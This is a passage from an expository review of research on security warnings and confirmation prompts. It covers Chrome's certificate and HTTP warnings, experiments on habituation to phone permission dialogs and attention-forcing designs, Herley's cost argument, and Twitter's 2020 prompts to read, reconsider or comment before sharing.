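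Felt and colleagues worried that some people might miss the "Advanced" link and think they could not continue. The researchers wanted to convince users rather than trick them. They monitored Chrome's help forum and found no complaints from people who could not find the link. This is only mildly reassuring, because people who believe the browser has blocked a site may just give up or open another browser.

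### How long should a browser remember?

Until 2015, Chrome discarded an override when the user restarted the browser, which on average happened after slightly less than a day. Google's engineers had chosen this rule because it was easy to program. Under this rule, a person who used a misconfigured site every day might have to dismiss the same warning every day. Keeping the override for longer would spare them this, but would also prolong the damage if they had mistaken a real attack for a false alarm.

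In *A Week to Remember* (2016), Weinberger and Felt tested six rules on 1,614,542 warnings. They measured adherence and the "regret rate", which is how often people who had overridden a warning turned back when they saw it again after the browser had forgotten their decision.

| How long Chrome remembered an override | Adherence | Regret rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Until restart | 56.4% | 16.0% |
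| One day | 63.0% | 15.7% |
| Three days | 66.8% | 17.4% |
| One week | 69.9% | 20.6% |
| One month | 74.4% | 25.6% |
| Three months | 75.3% | 25.9% |

The researchers accepted an increase of up to five points in the regret rate. One week gave the highest adherence within that limit, and Chrome adopted it in September 2015. The researchers acknowledge that another company might reasonably choose differently, and that the regret rate is a rough measure. Someone who proceeds past a warning and later turns back may have changed their mind about the first decision, or may only have been distracted.

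Adherence could have risen without anyone making better decisions. With the original rule, people heeded about 56 of every 100 warnings and overrode 44. If Chrome remembered their choices for longer and so showed 20 fewer of the warnings they would have overridden, they would heed 56 of 80, or 70%, which would account for the whole improvement from the one-week rule. Weinberger and Felt hope that people will take warnings more seriously when they see fewer unnecessary ones, but these adherence rates can't show whether that happened. Even if it didn't, sparing people repeated warnings is worthwhile.

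The result also supports the idea that repeated warnings had made Chrome's rate look worse than Firefox's. Weinberger and Felt found that Chrome's adherence rate could be higher or lower than Firefox's depending only on how long Chrome stored a user's decision to override a warning.

Chrome also cancels an override early if it later receives a valid certificate for the same site. For example, someone who clicks through a warning on a hostile café network regains protection after visiting the site from home. This doesn't help against an attacker who controls the person's connection all the time, as a government or an internet provider might.

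In a survey several months after the change, 49% of Australians and 60% of Americans said they did not know how long Chrome would remember their decision. In a separate group asked how long they would want it remembered, 58% of Australians and 51% of Americans said only once, while they were using the site. Most of that group therefore preferred something closer to the old rule, even though it would have meant more warnings. "Don't ask again" options in AI agents involve a similar trade-off.

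By 2018, the redesign and the longer memory had both been in use for more than two years. For *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (2018), Reeder, Felt and colleagues surveyed people who had just seen a real warning. They noted that better designs had raised adherence but that many people still did not understand the warnings, and concluded that further progress would require clearing up a range of smaller misunderstandings, each tied to a particular context. If they are right, making the buttons brighter again would probably not improve comprehension much.

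### Warnings for unencrypted sites in 2026

Chrome now shows a warning before opening an unencrypted public site, and the warning depends on keeping interruptions rare. Google first offered it as an option in 2022. Google turned it on in early 2026 for users who had chosen Chrome's stronger protection setting, and for everyone else that October.

Ten years earlier, such a warning would have appeared too often to be tolerable. Thompson and colleagues report that only 30% to 45% of page loads in Chrome used encrypted connections in 2015. The share reached 95% to 99% around 2020 and then levelled off. Even at that level, warning about every unencrypted page would have interrupted users about once in every 50 page loads.

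One of the two ways Google reduced the number of warnings was to exempt private addresses, such as the page for setting up a home router, because nobody owns such an address and no authority can easily certify it. An attacker would also have to be on the same local network to interfere. On Linux, where people use private sites more, excluding them raises the encrypted share from 84% to nearly 97%.

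The other change was to remember users' answers. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact* that Chrome asks on the first visit to a site and does not ask again unless the user stays away for at least two weeks. A regular visitor may therefore see the warning only once, whereas the one-week rule for certificate warnings made people reconsider from time to time. This makes the new warning less annoying but gives people fewer chances to correct a mistake.

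Google's early figures suggest that most people will seldom see the warning. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* that nearly 95% of desktop users see no such warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% see three or more. The rates are even lower on phones. Google expects the warnings to keep getting rarer as more sites adopt encryption. The figures don't show whether people respond sensibly when a warning appears.

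The new warning does not change the older certificate warnings, according to guidance for site owners from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. But Google will soon show a full-page warning for more certificates. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (3 December 2026), the Chrome security team announced that from 15 March 2027 the browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys of a widely used type called P-256. The change is part of a faster move towards encryption that quantum computers cannot break. Google has contacted the authorities that use these keys. If site owners do not replace their certificates by the deadline, visitors will see a full-page warning whether or not anyone is attacking their connection.

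## Three weeks of phone permission warnings and the study of habituation

Researchers could not tell from browser statistics whether people who clicked through a warning within seconds had stopped noticing it or had recognised a harmless fault. To find out, they had to control how often each person saw a warning and know which warnings that person should heed. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues did both in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). Over three weeks, the students in their field experiment became much more likely to install phone apps that the researchers had told them to refuse.

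### Habituation, habit and fatigue

Habituation is one of the simplest forms of learning. Biologists have found it in single-celled organisms as well as in people. An animal that stops reacting to a harmless noise saves its energy for things that matter. Habituation does not require a decision, or even awareness, so asking people whether they have habituated to a warning is not much use.

Vance and colleagues distinguish habituation from habit. A habit is a learned sequence of actions that a cue sets off automatically. For example, a person might read a warning and still click "OK" out of habit to get back to work. Habituation affects attention, before the person acts, so a habituated person might barely see what the warning says.

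A tired person responds less to everything, whereas a habituated person responds less only to the repeated stimulus and to others like it. Researchers can therefore separate the two by showing people something new and checking whether the response comes back, which would rule out fatigue as the cause.

Vance, Eargle and colleagues used this test in *The Fog of Warnings* (2019). They had 600 people sort pictures of Batman online and dismiss a routine notice about their score after each picture. After either the first or the fifteenth picture, each person saw a security warning or an unexpected picture of a yellow duck instead of the notice. People took about as long to dismiss the duck after fifteen pictures as after one, so they were not simply tired or rushing. But after fifteen pictures they reacted faster to the two security warnings that looked most like the notice, and clicked through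 them more often. The click-through rate rose from about 25% to 46% for a website's request to know their location, and from about 25% to 39% for a request to install a browser extension, although the second increase was only just statistically significant. The rate did not rise for two warnings that looked different from the notice.

Habituation can therefore carry over to a warning a person has not seen before. This may partly explain why some Chrome users treated malware warnings like the certificate warnings they resembled. The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation, which is that people had learned where to click.

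### Warnings in a brain scanner

Researchers can observe habituation more directly by scanning people's brains. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nerve cells. When people see the same picture again, some regions of the brain respond less, an effect called repetition suppression. Eye tracking gives similar evidence, because people's eyes stop at fewer points on a picture they have seen before, even if they don't remember seeing it.

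Vance and colleagues used both methods on 15 people, scanning them on five consecutive days. Each day the participants saw 40 computer warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how serious each one was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the other half were polymorphic, meaning their appearance changed each time. The changes included an added symbol, a red background, and animations that made the warning jiggle or grow.

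Activity in the parts of the brain that process vision fell as warnings recurred within a day, and activity in the insula, another region, fell from day to day. People's eyes stopped at an average of 9.1 points on a warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight. In the researchers' fitted trend, the number of stops fell by about 0.8 over a day's four showings and rose by about 0.4 by the next morning. Attention to the polymorphic warnings declined more slowly but did not recover any better overnight.

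The participants saw 160 images of warnings in about 15 minutes, far more than anyone would see on a phone. People who look less at a warning may also still respond well to it, since they can recognise and refuse a dangerous request at a glance. Vance and colleagues recognised this, and ran the field experiment to find out whether behaviour changed as well as attention.

### Choosing apps for three weeks

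The researchers built a website that looked like an independent app store and told students the study was about how people rank apps. Each weekday for three weeks, the store offered ten little-known apps from a new category, such as travel or finance. The students had to install three on their own Android phones and rank them.

Before each installation, the store showed a list of permissions that the app supposedly needed. Most were harmless, such as setting an alarm or changing the wallpaper. Four were not:

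- charging purchases to the user's credit card
- deleting the user's photos
- recording from the microphone at any time
- selling the user's web-browsing data

The researchers told the students never to install an app that asked for any of these permissions. They said they could not vouch for the store, and that students who reviewed too many dangerous apps might lose their course credit. Students had to pass a short quiz on the forbidden permissions before starting. Every override in this experiment was therefore a mistake under a rule the students knew, which is rarely true of overrides in field data.

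Of the 134 students who started, 102 took part for at least seven days, and the researchers analysed only those students' responses. The 102 students saw 7,248 warnings, an average of 4.7 each per weekday, and 2,695 of these listed a forbidden permission. For 55 students, the warning always had the same design. For the other 47, the design changed each time, with 16 variations in all, half of them animated. The researchers switched to a new set of four variations every four days to keep the warnings fresh.

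Students refused 87% of the apps with forbidden permissions at the start and 64% by the end. The two groups started at the same level, but students who always saw the same design ended at 55%, while those who saw changing designs ended at 76%.

These figures are adherence rates for dangerous apps only, because Vance and colleagues left the harmless apps out of their analysis. The results therefore don't show how well students discriminated between the two. If students never refused a harmless app, discrimination fell from 87 points to 64. If they refused some harmless apps out of caution in the first week and later stopped, it fell by less.

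The task also gave students a reason to become less careful. A student who refused an app had to choose another, because they still had to install three that day. After the first three choices, each further app had a 50% chance of asking for a forbidden permission, so finding a harmless replacement would take two more tries on average. Some of the decline may have come from students who read the warning but did not want to choose again.

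### How small losses add up

Vance and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the students' decisions about the dangerous apps. It gives the log-odds of refusing, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of refusing divided by the chance of installing. If *n* is the number of warnings that a student has already seen, then for a typical student:

same design: log-odds = 2.082 − 0.027*n*

changing designs: log-odds = 2.320 − 0.012*n*

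A log-odds value *x* corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + *e*^−*x*). At the start, a student who always sees the same design has odds of about 8 to 1 in favour of refusing, or 89%. Each warning reduces those odds by less than 3%, too little to notice from one day to the next. After 71 warnings, the average number the students saw, the odds are about 1.2 to 1, or 55%.

| Warnings already seen | Chance of refusing, same design | Chance of refusing, changing designs |
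| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 89% | 91% |
| 35 | 76% | 87% |
| 71 | 54% | 81% |

The small difference at the start could easily be due to chance. Changing the design mattered because it more than halved the loss from each warning. The model's 81% is higher than the 76% the researchers observed, partly because the model's figure is for a typical student, while the observed figure is an average over students who differed widely.

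This calculation leaves out recovery. The model adds 0.787 to the log-odds when a student sees a dangerous app after at least a day without warnings, which multiplies the odds of refusing by about 2.2. For a student who has seen 71 warnings of the same design, that would raise the chance of refusing from 54% to about 72% and undo about half of the three-week decline, at least for the first warning of the day. But the evidence for recovery is much weaker than the evidence for the decline. The recovery estimate is only 1.9 times its standard error, which is significant only on a one-sided test.

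Changing the warnings' design slowed the decline but did not stop it. The experiment lasted only 15 weekdays, so it is unclear whether students would eventually have got used to all the variations. Every student in that group also said afterwards that they had noticed the changes. Some may have guessed that the study was really about warnings and been more careful as a result.

### Making people act on the important words

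Another approach is to make people interact with the important part of a warning before they can proceed. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested several such designs on people they had recruited to review online games. One game appeared to need a software update, and a copy of a Windows dialog asked whether to install it. The dialog named the publisher as Microsoft for some people and as "Miicr0s0ft" for others, with zeros in place of two letters, which should have made them suspicious.

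In most of the experimental designs, the button for installing did not work at first:

- *Swipe* required people to move the mouse across the publisher's name from left to right.
- *Type* required them to type the name, and blocked pasting.
- *Reveal* hid the name and brought it back letter by letter over four seconds.
- *Highlight and delay* ran a yellow highlight from the button to the name, and kept the button disabled for five seconds.

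Another design printed the name in yellow on black, following American standards for safety signs, and let people click immediately. The researchers knew which publisher each person had seen, so each design's discrimination can be calculated from their counts. The scores below use unrounded rates.

| Design | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Installed from Microsoft | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
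| Ordinary dialog | 61% | 63% | 2 points |
| Yellow on black | 39% | 65% | 25 points |
| Swipe | 36% | 56% | 20 points |
| Reveal | 30% | 56% | 26 points |
| Highlight and delay | 31% | 60% | 28 points |
| Type | 32% | 60% | 27 points |

With the ordinary dialog, people were almost as willing to install software from the impostor as from Microsoft. The other designs cut installations from the impostor by about a third to a half, but reduced installations from Microsoft by much less, if at all, so they did more than make installation tedious. About 90 people saw each version, and the differences between the better designs are too small to rank them. The improvement for swipe on its own was not statistically significant.

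Many people noticed the false name and installed the software anyway. Of the 53 people who accepted the impostor's software in the ordinary dialog, 44 could not afterwards pick out its publisher from a list. Of the 31 who accepted it after typing the publisher's name, only 8 could not. Typing the name led many people to refuse software they would otherwise have installed unknowingly, but 24% of the people in that group still installed it after seeing the publisher's odd name. In pilot tests, such people often explained that their antivirus program would protect them.

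A second experiment suggests that a longer wait does not help people tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. With a five-second delay, 27% of people granted a game access to every file on their computer, and 36% granted a harmless request to store a cookie. With a ten-second delay, the figures were 19% and 24%, so the extra time put people off the harmless request at least as much as the dangerous one. The evidence is weak because each group had only about 35 people, but it is what one would expect if waiting beyond a few seconds only adds inconvenience.

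### What survived repetition

People in those experiments saw the dialog once. In a third experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues paid people to dismiss as many copies of a dialog as they could in five minutes. At first, the dialog's key line showed only how many they had dismissed, and "Yes" was the only answer available. After two and a half minutes, the line changed to an instruction to press "No" to finish early.

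Only 14% of people with the ordinary dialog pressed "No" the first time they could, and 61% never did. The slower designs allowed only about 22 dialogs before the change, so the researchers also made the change after 22 dialogs for some people with the ordinary dialog, but just 13% of them noticed it. With swipe, 58% of people noticed the change immediately, compared with 56% with reveal, 59% with highlight and delay, and about 73% with type.

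The yellow-on-black design did no better than the ordinary dialog, at 15% after the full period and 19% after 22 dialogs, although it had been among the better designs on first viewing. Testing a warning only once per person can therefore favor a design that will fail in daily use.

The experiment may overstate how well the slower designs work. People who were tired of repeatedly typing the same line had more reason to try the "No" button as soon as it worked. The experiment also had no groups that had seen only a few dialogs, so it could not show how much attention people had lost. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues added such groups in *Harder to Ignore?* (2014). From the fewest repetitions to the most, the share of people who noticed the change in the ordinary dialog fell by a factor of three. The share did not fall for "swipe" and "type", the two designs that made people interact with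 the text itself.

In *Replication*, Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) repeated part of this experiment with the original software. The table shows the share of people who noticed the instruction the first time it appeared, grouped by how many dialogs they had dismissed before then.

| Design and study | After 1 dialog | After 3 | After 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, 2014 | 47% | 40% | 21% |
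| Ordinary, 2019 | 28% | 22% | 15% |
| Swipe, 2014 | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Swipe, 2019 | 55% | 44% | 37% |

The swipe dialog again did better than the ordinary one at every stage, but this time it lost about a third of its effect after 20 dialogs. That makes sense, because people can learn to swipe as automatically as they click. In the 2013 experiment, people took a median of 37 seconds over their first swipe and under five seconds after practice. The researchers welcomed the faster times, but people may have sped up partly because they had stopped reading the words under the mouse. Typing is harder to do without reading, but it is slower and people find it annoying.

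### When ignoring warnings makes sense

All these designs assume that people ought to pay more attention. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that users are often right to ignore security advice. Following the advice takes everyone a little time every day, but it benefits only the few who would otherwise have become victims. Herley gives the example of an attack that affects 1% of users a year and takes each victim ten hours to put right. Averaged over all users, that is six minutes a year, or just under one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow uses more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack.

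Certificate warnings are one of Herley's main examples. As far as he could tell, every certificate error that users saw was a false alarm, so users who read the warnings carefully would spend time and gain nothing. Banks also bear most of the financial losses from online fraud, since American rules limit a customer's liability to $50 if they report an unauthorised transfer within two days of discovering it.

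Herley's argument has weaknesses. Today's losses occur while many people are being careful, and attacks would be more profitable if nobody was. Browser makers also could not tell which certificate errors were attacks, so nobody could be sure that none were. Even a very small share of real attacks could matter. Suppose reading a warning takes five seconds and always leads to the right decision, and a successful attack makes the user lose ten hours, or 36,000 seconds. Reading then saves time if more than one warning in 7,200 is real. Herley's case is strong for a daily chore that prevents a rare and modest harm, but weaker for an occasional warning about a serious one.

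### Habituation or a reasonable decision?

People who have habituated to a warning and people who have sensibly decided to ignore it will both click through quickly, and may not remember what it said. But habituated people can be expected to pay more attention after a break from the warning, or when it looks different, even if the danger is the same. People who decided to ignore it for good reason can be expected to start heeding it when the stakes rise or when real dangers become more common.

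Nearly all of the certificate warnings Herley discussed were false alarms, but 37% of the warnings in the field experiment listed a permission that students had agreed to refuse. Students had to read the warnings to follow the rule, and the forbidden permissions did not become rarer over the three weeks. When the researchers asked afterwards how much the permissions concerned them, students rated the forbidden ones 6.0 out of 7 on average and the harmless ones 2.0. They had evidently not concluded that the forbidden permissions were fine, although it takes no effort to express concern in a survey.

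However, nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that students might therefore have learned that the warnings were empty threats. That would be a reasonable inference from experience, which is much closer to Herley's explanation than to habituation.

Adherence fell by 32 points among students who saw the same design each time and by 11 among those who saw changing designs. Neither group came to any harm, so learning that the apps were safe should have reduced adherence equally in both. The 21-point difference is therefore good evidence that much of the 32-point decline came from seeing the same design repeatedly. It is not conclusive, because students might reasonably have supposed that a new-looking warning contained new information, and a red or flashing one might have seemed more serious. The remaining 11 points could be habituation,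 learning from experience, or weariness with the task.

Busse and colleagues tested the effect of financial stakes in a second experiment with 1,236 people. Participants had to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed by "Unknown". Some earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents, but lost all their earnings if they accepted a message from "Unknown". The bonuses lowered the rate of wrong acceptances by 12 to 14 percentage points. People can evidently pay more attention when they have money at stake, which supports Herley's argument.

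With the ordinary dialog, the rate of wrong acceptances was 16 percentage points higher among people who started with 20 safe messages than among those who started with one. The difference may reflect habituation, but the researchers also made dangerous messages much rarer for the people with more practice, at roughly one in 20 instead of one in two, and a sensible person would check less often when danger is rarer. A better test would keep the danger equally common, vary the number of repetitions, and give some people a real loss when they get it wrong.

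Both explanations can be true, since habituation is itself a crude way of saving effort on things that have never mattered. But they call for different designs. If people have stopped seeing a warning, changing its appearance or making them swipe across the text should help. If they are ignoring it for good reason, those measures only waste more of their time, and the remedy is to show fewer false alarms. Even after practice, a swipe adds three to four seconds to each dialog. At the field experiment's rate of 4.7 warnings a day, that is about 16 seconds a day, roughly 16 times what Herley's example would justify. The swipe would be worth the extra time only if it prevented a harm much more common or more serious than the one in that example.

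## Twitter's prompts to read or reconsider before sharing

In 2020 Twitter (now X) began showing prompts meant partly to protect the people who would read a user's posts, whereas browser and phone warnings mainly protect the person who sees them. It tried one prompt before people shared articles they had not opened, another before they sent offensive replies, and, around the American presidential election, an extra step before every share. The reply prompt reduced offensive replies by about 6% with no measurable fall in replies overall. The extra step reduced sharing by a fifth, but retweets of unreliable news outlets did not fall by a larger percentage than retweets of reliable ones.

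### Reading before retweeting

Retweeting means passing someone else's post on to one's own followers. On 10 June 2020 Twitter began asking some users of its Android app to open articles before retweeting them, as Wagner (2020), in *Read before you RT*, reported. The prompt worked like this:

1. The user tapped the retweet button on a post that linked to an article.
2. If the user had not opened the link on Twitter, a box appeared. According to Consumer Reports, it asked, "Want to read this before retweeting?"
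3. The user could then open the article or retweet it unread.

By September 2020, Twitter's prompt to read an article before sharing it also included the line "Headlines don't tell the full story", according to Gizmodo's *Twitter to Roll Out Prompt Warning You to Read the Dang Article* (2020).

Most confirmation prompts only let people continue or turn back. Twitter's prompt to read an article before sharing it also gave them an easy way to open the article. The prompt contained no information about the particular article, so people learned something only if they opened it. The prompt may also have worked by conveying disapproval. A Consumer Reports journalist who had read only the headline of an article about COVID-19 deaths felt "shamed" into going back to read the rest.

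Twitter announced its results on 24 September, after about three months. TechRadar's *Twitter prompt for making people read articles before re-tweeting is effective* reproduced the announcement. People opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and "people opening articles before RTing" increased by 33%. Some people opened the article and then decided not to retweet it, but Twitter did not say how many.

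These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. A 33% increase could mean that the number of people opening the article before retweeting rose from 10 in every 100 to about 13, or from 60 to 80. Twitter also did not say how many users it studied, how long it followed each one, or whether it compared them with people who saw no prompt. Consumer Reports asked how widely the company was testing the feature and got no answer. Its journalist found that the prompt stopped appearing within about an hour.

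The 33% figure is also ambiguous. It might mean that more people opened articles before retweeting, or that people who had opened the article made up a larger share of those who retweeted. The second could happen without anyone opening more articles. Suppose that 30 out of 100 people who would retweet an article have opened it, and the prompt leads 25 of the other 70 not to retweet. Then 30 of the remaining 75 have opened it, which is 40% instead of 30%, an increase of a third. Twitter's other figure suggests that people did open more articles, but the two figures don't show how much of the change came from people opening articles and how much from people deciding not to retweet.

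Twitter's prompt depends on whether a user has opened the link, which doesn't show whether they have read the article. Masters of Media's *Call to think* (2020) points out that Twitter would count a link as opened even if the user closed it immediately. Someone who had already read the article in another browser would still see the prompt. For them it is a false alarm, and they can sensibly retweet without opening the link again.

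Even careful reading prevents only some bad shares. Elon Musk, then just a prominent user of the site, welcomed the prompt because many headlines don't match their articles, a problem that reading the article does solve. Reading helps much less when the article itself is false, since it may leave the reader more convinced. Twitter published nothing on whether people shared fewer false articles, so it is unknown how well the prompt discriminated between false articles and accurate ones. Bill Fitzgerald, a misinformation researcher at Consumer Reports, noted that the prompt would not stop people who spread falsehoods on purpose. He suggested telling other users when someone had apparently shared an article without reading it, which would have given people a reason to worry about their reputation.

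Twitter planned to offer the prompt worldwide and to make it smaller after each user had seen it once. A smaller prompt is less annoying but easier to miss, and people would already have been noticing it less as they got used to it. The test results may therefore overstate the prompt's effect on someone seeing it for the twentieth time.

### Reconsidering an offensive reply

Twitter also spent 2020 testing a prompt for people about to send an offensive reply. Twitter (2021) acknowledged that its algorithm at first sometimes flagged sarcasm and friendly banter. The company improved the algorithm and in May 2021 began releasing the prompt in its phone apps, starting with accounts set to English. The prompt read, "Want to review this before Tweeting?", and users could send the reply, edit it or delete it. According to MPR News' *Want to send a mean tweet?* (2021), Twitter said that 34% of people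 in its earlier tests had revised their reply or decided not to send it.

A revised reply can be as rude as the original, so counting every revision as a success can overstate the prompt's effect. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) looked at what people had changed. Their randomised experiment ran for six weeks from 26 February 2021 and included 219,052 users. The first time a user wrote a reply in English that the algorithm rated as offensive, Twitter randomly assigned them to see the prompt or never to see it. Nobody saw more than two prompts a day.

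Before the experiment, outside annotators judged whether 1,929 replies that would have triggered the prompt were toxic. For 95% of the replies, a majority of annotators said yes, so about one prompt in 20 would have been a false alarm.

The table shows what happened to every 100 replies that triggered a prompt. The last three rows are estimates based on a sample of 100 revised replies that the researchers classified by hand.

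| What the user did | Replies out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Sent it unchanged | 69 |
| Cancelled it | 9 |
| Made it less offensive | 8 |
| Revised it but left it equally offensive | 13 |
| Made it more offensive | 1 |

People therefore cancelled or revised 31 of the 100 replies, but only about 17 of these were improvements. Almost a quarter of the revisions changed nothing of substance, and another 18% disguised a swear word, usually with asterisks. Twitter's later figures also don't separate improvements from other changes. The company said in 2022 that English-speaking users in the United States changed or deleted over 30% of the replies that triggered the prompt, and Portuguese-speaking users in Brazil about 47%. The Brazilian users may have improved or deleted more of their replies, or they may just have disguised more swear words.

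Over the six weeks, people in the prompt group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the 6.20 in the other group. The difference is much smaller than 17%, mainly because most offensive replies went out without a prompt. People in the prompt group wrote only about 1.9 replies each that qualified for one, probably in part because of the daily limit. The replies they cancelled or cleaned up account for roughly three quarters of the difference. The rest roughly matches another of the study's findings, that people in the prompt group wrote fewer such replies in the first place.

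The researchers counted offensive replies with the same algorithm that triggered the prompt. If asterisks got some replies past the algorithm, part of the 6.4% fall came from replies that were still as offensive but harder to detect. That would not explain the whole fall, because people cancelled 9% of the replies, and a majority of annotators judged 34% of a larger sample of revised replies inoffensive.

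The total number of replies, including harmless ones, was 1.3% higher in the prompt group. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the margin of error rules out a fall of much more than 1%. If the number of harmless replies stayed the same, the prompt's discrimination across all replies was about 6 percentage points, which is low but positive.

The algorithm did most of this sorting of offensive replies from harmless ones. Since 95% of the prompts were for offensive replies, even users who cancelled at random would have stopped far more offensive replies than harmless ones. Katsaros and colleagues do not report what users did with the harmless 5%, so it is unclear whether users themselves could tell the difference.

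### Whether the reply prompt had a lasting effect

Fewer people in the prompt group went on to write further offensive replies. Compared with the other group, 4.3% fewer people wrote at least two replies that qualified for a prompt, and 12.9% fewer wrote at least five. (The paper's discussion gives the second figure as 20%, but its counts, 8,232 people compared with 9,450, give 12.9%.) Katsaros and colleagues think people had become more careful about what they wrote.

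People may also have had fewer arguments, since someone who cancels an insult gets no angry response and so has less reason to write another insult. The study offers some support for this, since 2.9% of the responses to prompted users' replies were offensive, compared with 3.1% for the other group. The prompts continued throughout the six weeks, so the experiment can't show whether people would have stayed more polite after the prompts stopped.

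The prompt became less effective with repetition. People cancelled 11% of their replies the first time they saw it and a smaller share each time after that, while the share they sent unchanged rose. People who would go on to see five or more prompts responded to their first in much the same way as people who saw only one, so the decline was not just because the rudest users saw the most prompts. Habituation is an obvious explanation, but Katsaros and colleagues also suggest that people who had seen the prompt before were reconsidering their replies before pressing send. The replies that still triggered a prompt would then be the ones they really meant to send.

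Twitter designed the prompt for people in a "hot state", who say things in anger that they later regret. If the prompt worked by preventing such posts, people who saw it should have deleted fewer posts than people who didn't. Both groups deleted about 18 posts per person. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the prompt affected about two replies per person, so a small drop in deletions would have been hard to detect.

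The experiment also tested only one version of the prompt, so it cannot separate the effects of the pause, the extra tap and the embarrassment of learning that Twitter considered the reply offensive. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time, although they published several results unflattering to the prompt, including the one about asterisks.

### An extra step before every retweet

The third prompt appeared whatever people were sharing. From 20 October 2020, two weeks before the election, tapping the retweet button opened the screen for writing a quote tweet, which is a retweet with the user's own comment attached. Twitter encouraged users to add a comment, but if they left it blank and continued, the post went out as an ordinary retweet. Twitter (2020) said it hoped people would consider why they were sharing a post.

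Twitter (2020) reported that retweets fell by 23% and quote tweets rose by 26%, while the two combined fell by 20%. These figures are consistent only if about 94 of every 100 shares before the change were retweets and about 6 were quote tweets. After the change, there were about 72 retweets and 8 quote tweets for every 100 earlier shares.

Twitter found that 45% of the additional quote tweets consisted of a single word, and 70% had fewer than 25 characters. So for every 200 shares before the prompt, there were 40 fewer shares afterward and about one additional comment of 25 characters or longer. Twitter restored the ordinary retweet button on 16 December, saying that the prompt had not appeared to add context.

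Twitter claimed in November that the change slowed the spread of misleading information because it reduced sharing overall. That is probably true, but any change that made Twitter harder to use would have had the same effect.

### Whether the extra step discriminated

In *Sharing News Left and Right*, Ershov and Morales (2024) studied the change using data on more than 160,000 tweets by American news outlets. They compared how often people retweeted the outlets before and after 20 October, then compared outlets by political slant and factual reliability, as rated by other organisations.

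Ershov and Morales report in a summary of the paper that retweets of the outlets fell by more than 15% on average. The fall was no larger for outlets with poor factual ratings, and may have been slightly smaller, so by this measure the extra step did little or nothing to discourage sharing of unreliable outlets in particular.

An outlet's reliability is a rough measure of whether a story is true, because unreliable outlets publish plenty of true stories and reliable ones make mistakes. The study also covered only posts by news outlets, and the pause might have affected rumours started by ordinary users differently. Still, outlets with a poor record did not lose more retweets than the others, as they should have if the pause had led people to ask whether a story was credible.

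The political difference was much larger, with retweets falling by about 20% for liberal outlets and 5% for conservative ones. Ershov and Morales considered several explanations, including bots, the tone of the tweets and the outlets' own criticism of technology companies, and concluded that conservative users had responded less to the prompt. Data on individual users who shared news showed the same pattern. Even for tweets by college football teams, which have little to do with politics, the change had less effect on teams from mainly Republican counties than on teams from Democratic ones.

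An extra tap takes the same effort whatever a person's politics, so if effort were all that mattered, the two groups should have responded about equally, unless conservatives were more determined to share. The gap may mean that the step worked partly as a request from Twitter, which some users were more willing to follow than others. The study did not test this directly.

The drop in retweets also meant that fewer people went from Twitter to the outlets' own websites, especially those of liberal outlets. Most of the people who would have followed those links were presumably looking for ordinary news, so the extra step kept some of them from articles they would have wanted to read.

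The effect of the extra step is hard to isolate because on the same day Twitter stopped recommending posts that users' contacts had liked, which meant people saw fewer posts from accounts they did not follow. Swindells (2020), in *Revealed*, found that the two changes together seemed to hurt Joe Biden's tweets more than Donald Trump's. Trump had almost eight times as many followers, so he depended less on recommendations to reach people. That comparison covered only a few dozen tweets during an election campaign, but a similar effect might explain part of the gap between liberal and conservative outlets. The data on individual users make it less likely that this explains the whole gap, though people who see different posts will also share different posts. Twitter brought the recommendations back about a week after the election and kept the extra step for another month, so a study of those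 weeks might separate the effects of the two changes.

### The case for slowing everything down

Adding a step to all sharing might still reduce the spread of falsehoods more than that of other posts, even if users become no more discerning. Sinan Aral, who studies social media at MIT, told Swindells that platforms were slowing all information in the hope that the truth could catch up, since falsehoods travel faster. This is somewhat plausible because a drop in sharing compounds along a chain of shares. If everyone shares 20% less, a post that needs three shares in a row to reach someone will reach only about half as many people that way (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Posts that people see directly from accounts they follow would lose no reach. False stories would lose the most if they usually spread through long chains of strangers.

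But that depends on where the false stories come from. David Rand, another MIT professor, told Swindells that the biggest source of misinformation at the time was Trump, who could broadcast it directly to an enormous following. In that case, slowing the chains would give him a relative advantage. Aral also criticised the policy, because it slowed information indiscriminately and could favour one candidate over another.

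During the same election, Facebook instead changed its algorithm to make some content less visible. In an earlier version of their paper, Ershov and Morales (2021) found that sharing on Facebook fell relatively more for outlets with poor factual ratings, as intended. Users received no prompt and could not override the change, so it was much closer to a block than Twitter's extra step was.

### Labels on X

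Twitter still described the article and reply prompts as part of the service in 2022. Musk bought the company later that year, and it is unclear whether X shows either prompt in 2026.

Community Notes on X are corrections or explanations that users write and that appear under a post once enough other users have rated them helpful. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts reduces the sharing of false news* (2024) compared posts that received a note with similar posts, from 12 hours before the note appeared to 24 hours after. The note reduced retweets by 49%. People can still retweet the post without any extra step, so a note is not a confirmation prompt. But it reduced sharing of the posts it appeared on by more than twice as much as the October 2020 change reduced sharing overall, and it applied only to those posts.

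Notes arrive late because somebody has to write them and others have to rate them, and by then many people may already have shared the post. The study found that a note has a greater overall effect the sooner it appears. A prompt can interrupt even the first person who tries to share a post, but at that point the platform often doesn't know whether the post is true.

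## An experiment that separates the extra click from the message

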